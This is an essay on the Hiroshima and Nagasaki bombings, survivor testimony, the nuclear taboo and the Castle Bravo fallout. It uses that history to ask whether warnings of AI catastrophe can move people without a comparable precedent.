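# Hiroshima, survivor testimony and the missing precedent for AI catastrophe

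## What happened in 1945, and what it means for a warning to have a precedent

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. People who later warned of nuclear war could point to the two destroyed cities, photographs of them, and survivors' accounts. People who now warn of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems or their misuse, have no comparable event to point to. Scholars disagree about how much the memory of the bombings has restrained governments, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether anyone will act without a comparable disaster.

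### The two bombings

The Hiroshima bomb exploded at 8:15 on a Monday morning, about 600 metres above the city. Many residents had just left their shelters because the authorities had sounded the all-clear at 7:31, after a reconnaissance plane passed over. *The Realities of the Atomic Bombing*, by the City of Hiroshima, separates the damage into heat, blast and radiation. The ground near the hypocentre, the point directly below the explosion, reached 3,000 to 4,000°C, and the heat burned bare skin as far as 3.5 kilometres away. The blast flattened most wooden houses within two kilometres, often with people inside, and the fires that followed burned all day. According to the city's 1946 survey, the bomb completely destroyed 51,787 of Hiroshima's 76,327 buildings.

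Radiation killed more slowly and was harder to recognise. It damages the bone marrow, which makes blood, and people who had seemed unhurt lost their hair, bled, ran fevers and died days or months later. The City of Nagasaki's *At 11:02 a.m. August 9, 1945* reports that within one kilometre of the city's hypocentre, 96.7 per cent of people with burns died, as did 94.1 per cent of those with no visible injury.

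The first target that day was Kokura, but cloud covered it, and the crew flew on to Nagasaki with fuel for only one run. Nagasaki was overcast too until a gap opened. The bomb exploded five or six hundred metres north of the aiming point, over Urakami, the district where most of the city's Catholics lived. About 10,000 of them died.

It is still disputed whether radiation sickened people who entered Hiroshima after the bombing. The City of Hiroshima reports that many who came to search for relatives fell ill in the same way, and that many of them died. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program*, thinks it unlikely that anyone who entered later received more than 0.16 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) from the irradiated ground. That is well below the dose at which acute radiation illness usually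 begins.

### The dead and the survivors

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs destroyed military personnel records and killed whole families, leaving no one to report their deaths, and both cities held unknown numbers of forced labourers. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein found that most writers use one of two sets of figures, a "low" set that US officials produced in the 1940s and a "high" set that Japanese and international scientists produced in 1977.

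| Estimate | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| US government and military, 1940s | about 70,000 | about 40,000 |
| Japanese and international scientists, 1977 | about 140,000 | about 70,000 |
| RERF, deaths within two to four months | 90,000–166,000 | 60,000–80,000 |

The gap comes mostly from a disagreement about who was in the cities. Researchers estimated the dead by working out the share of people who died at each distance from the hypocentre and applying it to the number present, so missing commuters or labourers lowered the estimate. The British Mission to Japan used this method for Nagasaki and estimated 37,000 deaths, close to the 34,000 it drew from Japanese population records. Stafford Warren, who led the casualty survey for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, told Congress that he had no figure that was "more than a guess". The scientists of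 the 1970s added Korean forced labourers, commuters and other groups that the wartime statistics had missed. Wellerstein sees no good reason to take a midpoint between the low and high estimates. He also notices that writers who stress the need for the bombs tend to use the low figures, while those who stress the suffering tend to use the high ones, and he advises anyone who quotes a number to say who made it.

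Hiroshima also keeps a count of the dead by name, which is far below its own estimate of 140,000. Michiko Tanaka (2013), in *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll*, reported 88,978 confirmed deaths by the end of 1945, with 53,644 on the day of the bombing and 35,334 in the months after it. Miyano (2023), in *23 days until Hiroshima Summit*, reported that the total had risen only to 89,025 by March 2019.

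The bombings caused fewer deaths after 1945 than many people suppose. Leukaemia began to rise among survivors after two or three years and peaked after seven or eight, while the added risk of other cancers seems likely to last for the rest of survivors' lives. RERF estimates that radiation had caused about 1,900 cancers by 2000, and that it has caused between half as many and as many deaths from other diseases as from cancer. It has so far found no genetic harm in survivors' children. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024) puts the toll at 120,000 killed by the bombs and a "comparable number" dead of burns and radiation injuries in the months and years that followed. The total, about 240,000, is close to the 246,000 reached by adding RERF's upper estimates for the two cities. On RERF's figures, nearly all of the later deaths must have come within months.

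Japanese people call the survivors *hibakusha*, a word they also use for people harmed by nuclear tests. Counts vary with the definition. In the 1950 census, about 280,000 people said they had been exposed to the bombings, which excludes anyone who entered the cities afterwards. The government began issuing survivors' certificates in 1957, and the number of holders peaked at 372,264 in 1981 (*Japan's Population of Atomic Bomb Survivors Falls Below 100,000*, 2025). The Nobel Committee uses a much broader count of 650,000. Some survivors learned late that they qualified. *Japan A-Bomb Survivors to Attend Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes Hideto Matsuura as one of the youngest survivors. He was in the womb when the bomb exploded three kilometres from his mother, grew up believing he was only a survivor's child, and obtained his certificate at 31.

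### What a precedent does for a warning

Events like these can become experiential anchors, meaning real events that people treat as proof that a harm they have been warned about can happen. (This differs from "anchoring" in psychology, where a first number influences later estimates.) An anchor can serve three purposes, and an event that serves one well may serve the others badly.

A precedent can show that a harm is possible. American scientists and officials already knew that the bomb worked, because they had tested one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. For almost everyone else, Hiroshima was the proof. The online essay *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* makes the central point that by the start of the Cold War the world had "a concrete example" of what the weapons did. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave only a faint idea of the danger of fallout,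 the radioactive dust that drifts and settles after a nuclear explosion, because both bombs burst high in the air and left little of it. Fallout came to worry people greatly in the 1950s. Nobody has seen a war fought with thousands of much larger weapons either, so the Nobel Committee and everyone else who says that a nuclear war "could destroy our civilisation" are extrapolating from 1945.

An anchor can also show what the harm is like for those who undergo it, which testimony does better than casualty tables. Terumi Tanaka (2024), in his *Nobel Prize lecture* for the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo, described walking into Nagasaki with his mother at 13, three days after the bombing. He found one aunt's charred body in the remains of her house, 400 metres from the hypocentre, and his grandfather crouched near death with burns over his whole body. Five of his relatives died. He remembered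 becoming "almost devoid of emotion" as he walked past injured people whom nobody was helping. The Nobel Committee had such accounts in mind when it wrote that the hibakusha "help us to describe the indescribable".

A warning must also show its audience that the harm can happen to people like them. An American in 1945 could believe everything in the newspapers about Hiroshima and still think of atomic bombing as something that happened to an enemy, in a war that was nearly over. Tanaka addressed that distance in Oslo when he asked his listeners to picture 4,000 warheads ready for immediate launch and told them, "Any one of you could become either a victim or a perpetrator". Scientific American's *Historian Contemplates Ugly Reality of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* does the same on a smaller scale by presenting a bomb over "your city" as "a realistic possibility".

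### Who carried the event to others

Very few people from outside Japan saw either city in 1945, so the rest of the world relied on reports by people with different purposes.

On 9 August, UPI (1945) reported to American readers that as many as 200,000 of Hiroshima's 340,000 people were dead or injured, and that the Japanese were still surveying "seared and blistered corpses". The scale of the killing was therefore public almost at once, but readers had no individual victim to follow until a year later, when John Hersey's article "Hiroshima" told the stories of six survivors.

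Officials and doctors also kept records. An American military document of 8 August 1945, quoted in The Japan Times, put the dead at 100,000 or more and blamed Japan's military leaders for having "needlessly sacrificed" them. A writer could thus state the scale of the deaths frankly and use it to defend the bombing. Japanese and American medical teams began to examine survivors soon afterwards. American scientific bodies then set up the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission to study the long-term effects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiation Effects Research Foundation (Japan Program)*. The foundation took over that work, and most knowledge of radiation and cancer in the survivors comes from these two institutions.

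Yoshito Matsushige photographed injured people in Hiroshima on the day of the bombing, and Shigeo Hayashi and Shunkichi Kikuchi arrived in the following weeks. The City of Hiroshima publishes pictures by all three alongside US Army photographs. A picture of a mushroom cloud, or of a flattened district seen from the air, shows what the weapon can do but not the people underneath. Scientific American's article found the same gap in the photographs it discussed and referred its readers to Hersey instead.

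The survivors themselves reached a wide public later. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed them in Hiroshima in 1962, wrote in an essay carried by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that some had taken on a "survivor mission", a lifelong commitment to fighting the force that had nearly killed them. Many others kept silent for years, for reasons including illness, prejudice and American censorship during the occupation.

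### From 1945 to 2024

Most of the dates below come from Tanaka's lecture, so they trace the survivors' movement more closely than they trace nuclear strategy.

- 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Allied forces occupy Japan until 1952 and restrict what survivors and journalists can publish for part of that time.
- 1946: *The New Yorker* gives a whole issue to Hersey's "Hiroshima".
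- 1954: On 1 March an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific showers fallout on Japanese fishing boats. All 23 crew members of one of them, the Daigo Fukuryu Maru, develop acute radiation sickness. More than 30 million people in Japan sign a petition against atomic and hydrogen bombs.
- 1955–57: Hiroshima hosts the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs. In August 1956 survivors found Nihon Hidankyo, to demand state compensation and the abolition of nuclear weapons. A first law on survivors' medical care follows in 1957.
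- 1978 and 1982: Survivors travel to New York for two United Nations special sessions on disarmament and speak in the General Assembly Hall. Large anti-nuclear rallies in Europe also ask them to testify.
- 2013–17: Survivors testify at three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries vote to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The states that possess such weapons stay out.
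- 2024: Nihon Hidankyo receives the Nobel Peace Prize.

The number of survivors who can still testify is falling. In March 2026 there were 91,105 certified survivors, with an average age of 86.66, according to Jiji Press's *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement* (2026), local survivors' groups in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures have closed, and Nihon Hidankyo plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to dissolve.

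### Two disputes

AI has produced alarming incidents, including suicides and even murder that people have linked to the technology (Tangermann, *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*), but it has caused no disaster on anything like the scale of Hiroshima. Even so, leading AI researchers have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

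The older dispute is over how much of the world's nuclear fear and restraint came from Hersey's reporting, the photographs and the survivors' testimony. In his *Award ceremony speech* as chair of the Nobel Committee, Frydnes (2024) credited the hibakusha with a unique part in creating the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is morally unacceptable, not merely unwise. But he also said that the taboo rests partly on "mutual fear of the abyss". People who doubt the power of testimony build on that point, giving more of the credit to deterrence (holding back from attack for fear of retaliation) and tracing public dread to sources other than Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

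The newer dispute is about whether people will act on AI without such an event, or with some substitute for it. Many people assume that governments will do nothing until there is a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real. The forum post *Warning shots* (2026) describes and rejects this assumption, arguing that concern has grown for years without a disaster and that job losses might move voters sooner. Others would base the case for action on harms people already know about.

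For each dispute the main views come first, in their holders' own terms, and the evidence on the points where they part comes after.

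## The view that survivors' testimony has restrained nuclear war

People who credit the hibakusha with keeping nuclear weapons unused since 1945 argue that when survivors describe what the bomb did to them and their families, listeners who had thought of it in terms of explosive power or military advantage begin to think of burned and sick people. Once enough people think this way, using the bomb comes to seem shameful, whatever the military case. Leaders then hold back, because they share the feeling or because they know that voters, allies and other governments do.

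The Chugoku Shimbun reporter Miyano (2024) wrote in *Time to honor hibakusha and act* that the survivors' courage "has prevented a third use of nuclear weapons in war". Tanaka's *Nobel Lecture* (2024) more cautiously credits the movement with "a major role" in creating the nuclear taboo.

John Hersey wrote that what had kept the world safe since 1945 "has not been deterrence… so much as it's been memory", meaning the memory of Hiroshima. Iain MacGregor quotes the remark in Engelsberg Ideas' *John Hersey and the horrors of Hiroshima*. Memory can outlast the witnesses, so if Hersey was right, an article or a school lesson could have some of the restraining effect of a survivor's testimony. Hancock, in *The Most Important News Story Ever Printed*, argues that public revulsion at Hersey's own article grew over the years into a moral ban. Hancock also quotes the journalist Lesley Blume, who wrote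 that since 1946 no leader "could threaten nuclear action without an absolute knowledge of the horrific effects".

Any step in the sequence could fail. A student may weep at a survivor's story and still think the bombing was right, and a government may ignore a horrified public. There is good evidence that survivors spoke and found audiences, and fairly good evidence that some leaders felt bound, but much less evidence about the steps in between.

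### From silence to organised witness

For the first decade most survivors kept quiet. Tanaka told his audience in Oslo that the occupying forces had silenced them for seven years and that the Japanese government had abandoned them. Prejudice kept many silent after the occupation ended. Michiko Murata, who heads a Tokyo office that helps survivors, said that some could not get jobs or life insurance and that others left their home towns to hide in the Tokyo crowds, according to a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, *В Японии создают архивы воспоминаний хибакуся для предотвращения ядерной угрозы*. Survivors who met in Hiroshima in March 1956 declared in their "Message to the World", "We have kept our silence, hid our faces, scattered ourselves".

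In October 1949, Hiroshima citizens broke the occupation's rules to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb, according to Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). But survivors had no national organisation until 1956. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini in 1954 set off a mass petition in Japan and then the first World Conferences against nuclear weapons. Survivors who took part in those conferences founded Nihon Hidankyo in Nagasaki on 10 August 1956. Their declaration promised to "save humanity from its crisis through the lessons learned from our experiences", and to save themselves at the same time.

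Survivors spent much of their effort on the second half of that promise. The Japanese government held that the whole nation should bear the sacrifices of war equally, and it has never paid compensation for the people the bombs killed. The laws that survivors won in 1957, 1968 and 1994 gave medical care and benefits to the living. To press for compensation, survivors had to collect evidence about their own lives. Nihon Hidankyo's 1985 national survey documented illness, psychological scars and difficulty finding work, and Tanaka said the results strengthened the case for both compensation and abolition.

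Survivors also took their accounts abroad. *Hibakusha group receives Nobel Peace Prize* (Diaz-Maurin and Gaulkin, 2024) dates the first delegation to the United States to 1974, when its members petitioned the United Nations to support a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Nearly 40 representatives went to New York for the UN special sessions of 1978 and 1982, where they also spoke in local schools. They later put up exhibitions about the bombings in the General Assembly's lobby during conferences reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks the two special sessions did a great deal to raise popular interest in disarmament, though she does not single out the survivors' contribution.

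The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the survivors' clearest political success. In 2012 Norway proposed a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and survivors testified at all three conferences that followed. Tanaka said that governments took this testimony very seriously and that it led to the treaty negotiations. Daniel Högsta of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, called the testimony "crucial" to the treaty's adoption. Both men campaigned for the treaty, so they may overstate the effect. But the order of events fits their account, and the conferences were about what the weapons do to people, which survivors knew best.

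Nobody can say how many of the 122 governments that voted for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would have done so without the testimony. None of them had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, so testimony has yet to persuade the governments whose restraint the argument is about.

### The Nobel Committee's reasoning

When Jørgen Watne Frydnes presented the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, he credited Nina Tannenwald with the term "nuclear taboo". Her own research shows that officials already spoke of a taboo in the 1950s, but she made it a subject of systematic study. Frydnes said that a worldwide movement arose in response to the bombings and that a norm against using nuclear weapons gradually developed. He called the norm fragile, said it grows more fragile with time, and concluded, "We therefore need reminding."

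Survivors do the reminding. Their stories "humanise history", he said, and connect those who were there with everyone else. He also gave reasons to expect people to forget. Governments often want to move on so that nobody holds them to account, and forgetting spares other people the distress of sharing in someone else's suffering.

Frydnes thus credited testimony with both helping to create the taboo and maintaining it. Survivors could be what keeps the taboo from fading even if fear of retaliation or of fallout did most to create it. This second claim is easier to defend and matters more for the future. But Frydnes offered no way to separate the survivors' influence from that of the scientists, churches and non-nuclear governments that also opposed the bomb.

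Accounts of individual listeners give some idea of how survivors' testimony affects people. The day after the Nobel Peace Prize ceremony, Teruko Yokoyama, who survived Nagasaki, spoke at a secondary school in Oslo about her younger sister. The sister had been in and out of hospital since the bombing, had said that she was no use to her family and wanted to die, and died at 44. Trond Oldernes, a 20-year-old student, had learned about the bombings from textbooks but was shocked to hear the survivor's emotions (Shimotaka and Miyano, 2024, *Nihon Hidankyo awarded Nobel Peace Prize*). In the United States, Hibakusha Stories brought survivors to schools around New York for more than a decade. Its director, Kathleen Sullivan, remembers a student who said, "I never really thought about how badly people were hurt".

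Both students seem to have known already that the bombings had happened. The talk gave them a sense of what the bomb did to particular people, which the second step requires. But they were young people at school, and neither had to weigh the story against a war that their own country was losing. Researchers have tried to create that kind of choice in survey experiments. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes an "impressive, if contested" body of results in which moral norms influence the public less than this view needs, but argues that the research is badly framed.

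### Tannenwald's nuclear taboo

The best evidence that leaders have felt bound not to use nuclear weapons comes from Tannenwald's work on American decisions. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) begins with cases that deterrence cannot explain. The United States had no nuclear rival until 1949 and was far ahead of the Soviet Union for years afterwards, yet it did not use the bomb again. It lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear ones, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands, perhaps trusting that the other side would not use its nuclear weapons.

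Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons with a nuclear taboo, which she takes to forbid only first use. The taboo is a belief that such use is wrong, which is separate from non-use itself, since a state might refrain for many reasons unrelated to right and wrong. In her account, the taboo stops leaders from using nuclear weapons when they otherwise might. It also leads them to put a small nuclear shell in the same category as a hydrogen bomb, and a large conventional bomb in a different one. As a side effect, very destructive conventional bombing may draw less criticism. She argues that the record of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, but does not claim that the taboo explains most of it.

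The Korean War is the most useful of Tannenwald's cases here because it involves a president who had seen evidence of what the bomb did. Military leaders had practical reasons not to use atomic weapons in 1950. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. In March 1951, however, a research group from Johns Hopkins University found many large targets, but judged American forces unprepared for nuclear war on the battlefield. Tannenwald traces part of that unreadiness to Truman, who had never wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

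American officials also had to consider opinion abroad. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would seriously harm the United States even if ordinary bombs could have achieved the same military result. Later that month Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using it, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Diplomats reported complaints that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans.

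Truman also objected to using nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that when the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, "Truman refused". Truman remembered that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000". Tannenwald judges that his abhorrence of the weapon after Hiroshima was probably a critical factor. This abhorrence seems to date from 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when he received reports and photographs of the bomb's effects and ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

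This is about as close as her evidence comes to the sequence the testimony view describes. A leader learned what the weapon had done, was horrified, and later refused to use it when some of his generals wanted to. But Truman learned this in 1945 from official reports and pictures, and no survivor had spoken to him.

Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and felt none of this. He thought atomic weapons were cheaper than conventional ones and saw a good target near Kaesong. His National Security Council discussed the subject seven times that spring. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would have to destroy the "tabu" on the bomb, and Dulles admitted that in the present state of world opinion "we could not use an A-bomb". In May the council approved a plan for atomic strikes on China if the peace talks failed. Within weeks China accepted terms. Tannenwald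 concedes that China's decision largely explains why the bomb was not used, and claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to it and gained time. Still, these discussions are hard to explain away, because the men were complaining in private about an inhibition they did not share and wanted to remove.

The dates are a bigger problem for the testimony view. Dulles and Eisenhower were worrying about the taboo in March 1953, three years before survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo and while most survivors were still silent, so organised testimony cannot have created the constraint the two men felt. In her 2005 article, Tannenwald credits a broader set of causes. In 1948 a UN commission put atomic bombs into a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". In 1950 some 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition, which opposed the bomb but was also partly an instrument of Soviet policy.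 From 1954 protests grew over fallout from tests. Anyone who holds the testimony view therefore has to attribute any early influence of Hiroshima to the first reports, the photographs and Hersey, and accept that survivors strengthened a norm that had already begun to form.

The same article also supports the view in another way. Tannenwald finds that no particular moral stigma attached to the bomb in 1945, when about 86 per cent of Americans polled approved of its use. Even after the bomb had destroyed two cities, protesters and non-nuclear states had to persuade people that it was unacceptable, and they did so against the wishes of the American government. On this reading, the absence of the nuclear powers from the 2017 treaty is less of a problem than it looks, since the taboo constrained Dulles even though he did not accept it.

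By the Vietnam War, survivors had been organised for years, and some American officials had come to believe in the taboo themselves. Rusk, by then secretary of state, objected to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam because of the fallout, the political damage and above all the killing of civilians. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted in 1997 that using them would have been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". The timing fits the testimony view much better, but neither man mentions the survivors in the remarks Tannenwald quotes.

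The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that there is a taboo. He describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up out of prudence because they fear setting a precedent that others might follow. Tannenwald answers that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt an obligation, and that she found very little worry about precedent in the records of the Korean War. Their disagreement would matter most after a nuclear weapon had been used, because a taboo can survive a violation if other people respond with enough outrage, while a tradition breaks easily.

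### The witnesses and their successors

The official count of survivors fell by 8,025, to about 91,000, in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press. The Japan Times reported that in April 2025 only 29 survivors in Hiroshima were willing and able to speak in public, and their average age was 87.6. Tanaka said in Oslo that in ten years there might be only a handful left who could give first-hand testimony.

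Since 2012 the city of Hiroshima has trained "memory keepers", who learn survivors' accounts and tell them on the survivors' behalf. In 2025 there were about 240, eight for every survivor still speaking, and they visit schools across Japan. Some survivors' children have taken on the work too. DW reports that Takako Nakamura, the daughter of a Nagasaki survivor, began speaking as a family witness in February 2026 after she retired. Jiji Press' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads* (2026) reports that 18 second-generation groups, with 1,999 members, work with Nihon Hidankyo. Survivors' children already head five of Nihon Hidankyo's prefectural organisations.

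Other people are saving the accounts in forms that don't need a speaker. Tanaka praised the No More Hibakusha Project, which has spent nearly 15 years building an archive of testimonies and of the movement's papers. Since 2007, students at Motomachi High School in Hiroshima have worked with survivors to paint scenes from their memories. Interactive systems also let a visitor ask a question, and a computer plays the closest answer that a survivor recorded in advance.

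These methods cannot reproduce the authority of someone who was there. Adnkronos' *2,000 Children of A-Bomb Survivors Support Hidankyo Movement* reports that one survivor's child, responding to a survey, said "I don't have any experience like those of atomic bomb survivors" and so could not talk about it clearly. A memory keeper can give an accurate account of a burned relative, but a sceptical listener can no longer question the person who found the body.

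### What should follow if the view is right

If testimony restrains governments, leaders should sometimes hold back even when they have no retaliation to fear. They have, but they would also have done so if their restraint came from moral objections unrelated to the survivors. The view more specifically predicts that restraint will be strongest where people have heard the most testimony. Japan is an awkward case for this prediction because survivors have spoken there for 70 years, yet the government relies on American nuclear weapons for protection and has not joined the ban treaty. Tanaka was angry enough about this that he planned to raise it with the prime minister when he returned from Oslo. A defender could reply that the taboo is against using nuclear weapons, and that a country can rely on them for protection and still be horrified by the idea of firing one.

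The view also implies that the taboo should weaken as the last survivors die. Sayuri Romei of the German Marshall Fund told Diaz-Maurin and Gaulkin that without first-hand accounts, later generations will find the human cost harder to imagine and the taboo will loosen. One would then expect leaders to threaten nuclear use more freely and the public to mind less. Some of this may already be happening, since Frydnes spoke in 2024 of open and repeated threats. But the war in Ukraine, the general build-up of arsenals, and the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons could each make threats more common on its own.

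Hersey's version leads to a more hopeful forecast. If the memory of Hiroshima has restrained nuclear war, then books, recordings and trained memory keepers could preserve that memory, and students who hear a memory keeper should respond much as students who hear a survivor do. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups, but only for the few years that survivors can still speak.

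## The view that nuclear fear came mainly from other sources

Some historians and strategists think that survivors did little to cause people's fear of nuclear war or to prevent such a war since 1945. They point out that Americans were frightened within hours of hearing about Hiroshima, years before any survivor had spoken to them. The mass protests of the 1950s began after a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. And governments had a simpler reason to hold back, since they expected the other side to retaliate. These points are independent, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

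### August 1945

The first news bulletin about Hiroshima went out at 11:03 a.m. Eastern time on 6 August. That evening the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told his listeners, "For all we know, we have created a Frankenstein!" He warned that an enemy could soon turn an improved version of the bomb on them. The historian Paul Boyer collected many such reactions in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). On 7 August the St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that science might have "deeded an earth in ruins to the ants". The Milwaukee Journal imagined a chain of atomic destruction sweeping the planet like a forest fire.

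These writers knew almost nothing about what had happened to the people of Hiroshima. Smoke and dust had blocked the view of the photographic planes, and the government released only approved pictures. When the bomber's crew spoke to reporters on Guam, General Curtis LeMay kept interrupting to tell the crew what not to say.

Americans thought instead about their own cities. The broadcaster Don Goddard asked his audience to imagine Denver and its 350,000 people there one moment and gone the next. Boyer's *Fallout* (1998) reports that the Milwaukee Journal printed a map of Milwaukee with Hiroshima's circles of destruction drawn over it. Patricia Munk of New York State, just home from hospital with her second son, wrote that she had spent most of the week in or near tears and at moments regretted bringing children into such a world. The conservative Chicago Tribune and the liberal New Republic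 published nearly identical pictures of survivors living among ruins. The New York Herald Tribune admitted that one "forgets the effect on Japan" as one's own universe trembles.

On this evidence, a map and a population figure were enough to persuade Americans within about two days that the same harm could happen to them. They felt little remorse. Most approved of the bombings, and some wished the air force had destroyed more cities. Anyone who believes that fear of the bomb grew out of pity for its victims has to explain why so many Americans in 1945 were afraid of the bomb but did not pity the people it had hit.

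Boyer's evidence comes mainly from editors, broadcasters, clergymen and people who wrote letters. They may have been gloomier than the crowds who celebrated in the streets when Japan surrendered. Surveys reported in Eberhart (2020), a reposted article of the period, at least show that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb by August 1946. Hersey's "Hiroshima" came out only at the end of that month.

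These arguments reduce the role of survivor testimony in nuclear fear much more than the role of the bombing itself. Americans were reacting to the news that one bomb had destroyed a city. Some Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an empty place before using it in war, and nobody can know whether that would have frightened the public as much.

### Older pictures of doom

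The historian of science Spencer Weart argues that so many people thought of the end of the world by the first evening because they already had the images. In *Nuclear Fear*, Weart (1989) uses newspapers, films, television, fiction and advertisements to trace mad scientists, monstrous mutants and Armageddon through the history of atomic physics, and finds that people associated these images with the subject from its beginnings. According to Crease, in *Nuclear fear revisited*, the plots of nuclear disaster stories resemble stories that people told before anyone knew of nuclear energy, and some from before modern technology.

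H. G. Wells put an atomic bomb in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He took the idea from the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had written about the energy that radioactive substances give off as they slowly decay. Wells supposed that someone would learn to release it all at once. A notice in Scientific American that May said he described the weapon so definitely that he "almost convinces one it exists". When the real bomb appeared, commentators around the world compared it to stories they already knew. They mentioned Prometheus, the Tower of Babel and Faust, and most often Frankenstein's monster, according to American Heritage's *Atomic Aftermath*.

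In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Weart calls nuclear imagery "one of the most powerful complexes of images ever created outside of religions" (quoted in Gordin, 2012). He is persuasive about why the fear took the form it did, but less so about why it came when it did. By 1945, readers had enjoyed Wells's bomb as fiction for 31 years without worrying about it. Radiation was at first seen as a marvel, and Scientific American's review describes Weart's book as a history of how it went from "Gee Whiz!" to "OH NO!". Hiroshima led people to treat the old stories as a forecast.

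### Castle Bravo

The United States began testing nuclear weapons at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, in 1946. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, it set off a hydrogen bomb there, the first it had tested that was small enough to use as a weapon. Planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. It was 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The explosion left a crater a mile wide.

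The planners were also badly wrong about the fallout. A hydrogen device tested in 1952 had produced fairly little, so they thought they could go ahead without evacuating the nearby atolls. Wellerstein explains in Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) that they expected such a hot cloud to carry its radioactive material into the stratosphere and hold it there for weeks or months while the most dangerous part decayed. But Bravo exploded at ground level, and its fireball sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, which became coated with radioactive material and began to fall within hours. American officials blamed a change in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reject that explanation in *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history published by the US Defense Department.

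About five hours after the explosion, white powder began to fall on Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away. Many people there took it for snow, played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The Americans moved them out two days later. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 to an atoll that was still badly contaminated, and in 1985 more than 300 of them left again on a Greenpeace ship. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for as much as 55 per cent of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

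The Daigo Fukuryu Maru, or Lucky Dragon No. 5, was fishing for tuna about 87 miles east of the explosion and 14 miles outside the danger area that the US Navy had declared. The navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, without regard to safety. The 23 men on board saw the western sky light up before dawn. Later, gritty flakes fell for two hours, so thickly that the men left footprints on the deck, and some of them tasted the flakes. By the time they reached their home port of Yaizu on 14 March, their skin was blistered and their hair was coming out in clumps.

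Some of their tuna had gone to market before anyone knew it was radioactive. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market. A normal fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute, and one of theirs gave 60,000. Shoppers all over Japan stopped buying fish, and reports that the emperor had given it up made matters worse. Other boats then came home with radioactive catches, and by December the Japanese had dumped around a million pounds of fish.

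American officials kept saying there was no danger. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, called the test "routine". Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that caustic coral had burned the fishermen and claimed that they must have sailed into the danger area. In private he suspected that the boat was a Soviet "spy outfit". The US embassy announced that ocean currents would make any radioactivity harmless within a few miles. That summer a Japanese expedition found high radioactivity 350 miles from the test site, and found that plankton were absorbing it and passing it along the food chain to tuna.

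These reassurances probably did more harm than silence would have, because reporters could check them with a Geiger counter at any dock. Strauss also partly undercut his own reassurances at a press conference on 31 March. In an account of Bravo that the National Security Archive calls generally misleading, he acknowledged that a hydrogen bomb could be "made large enough to take out a city".

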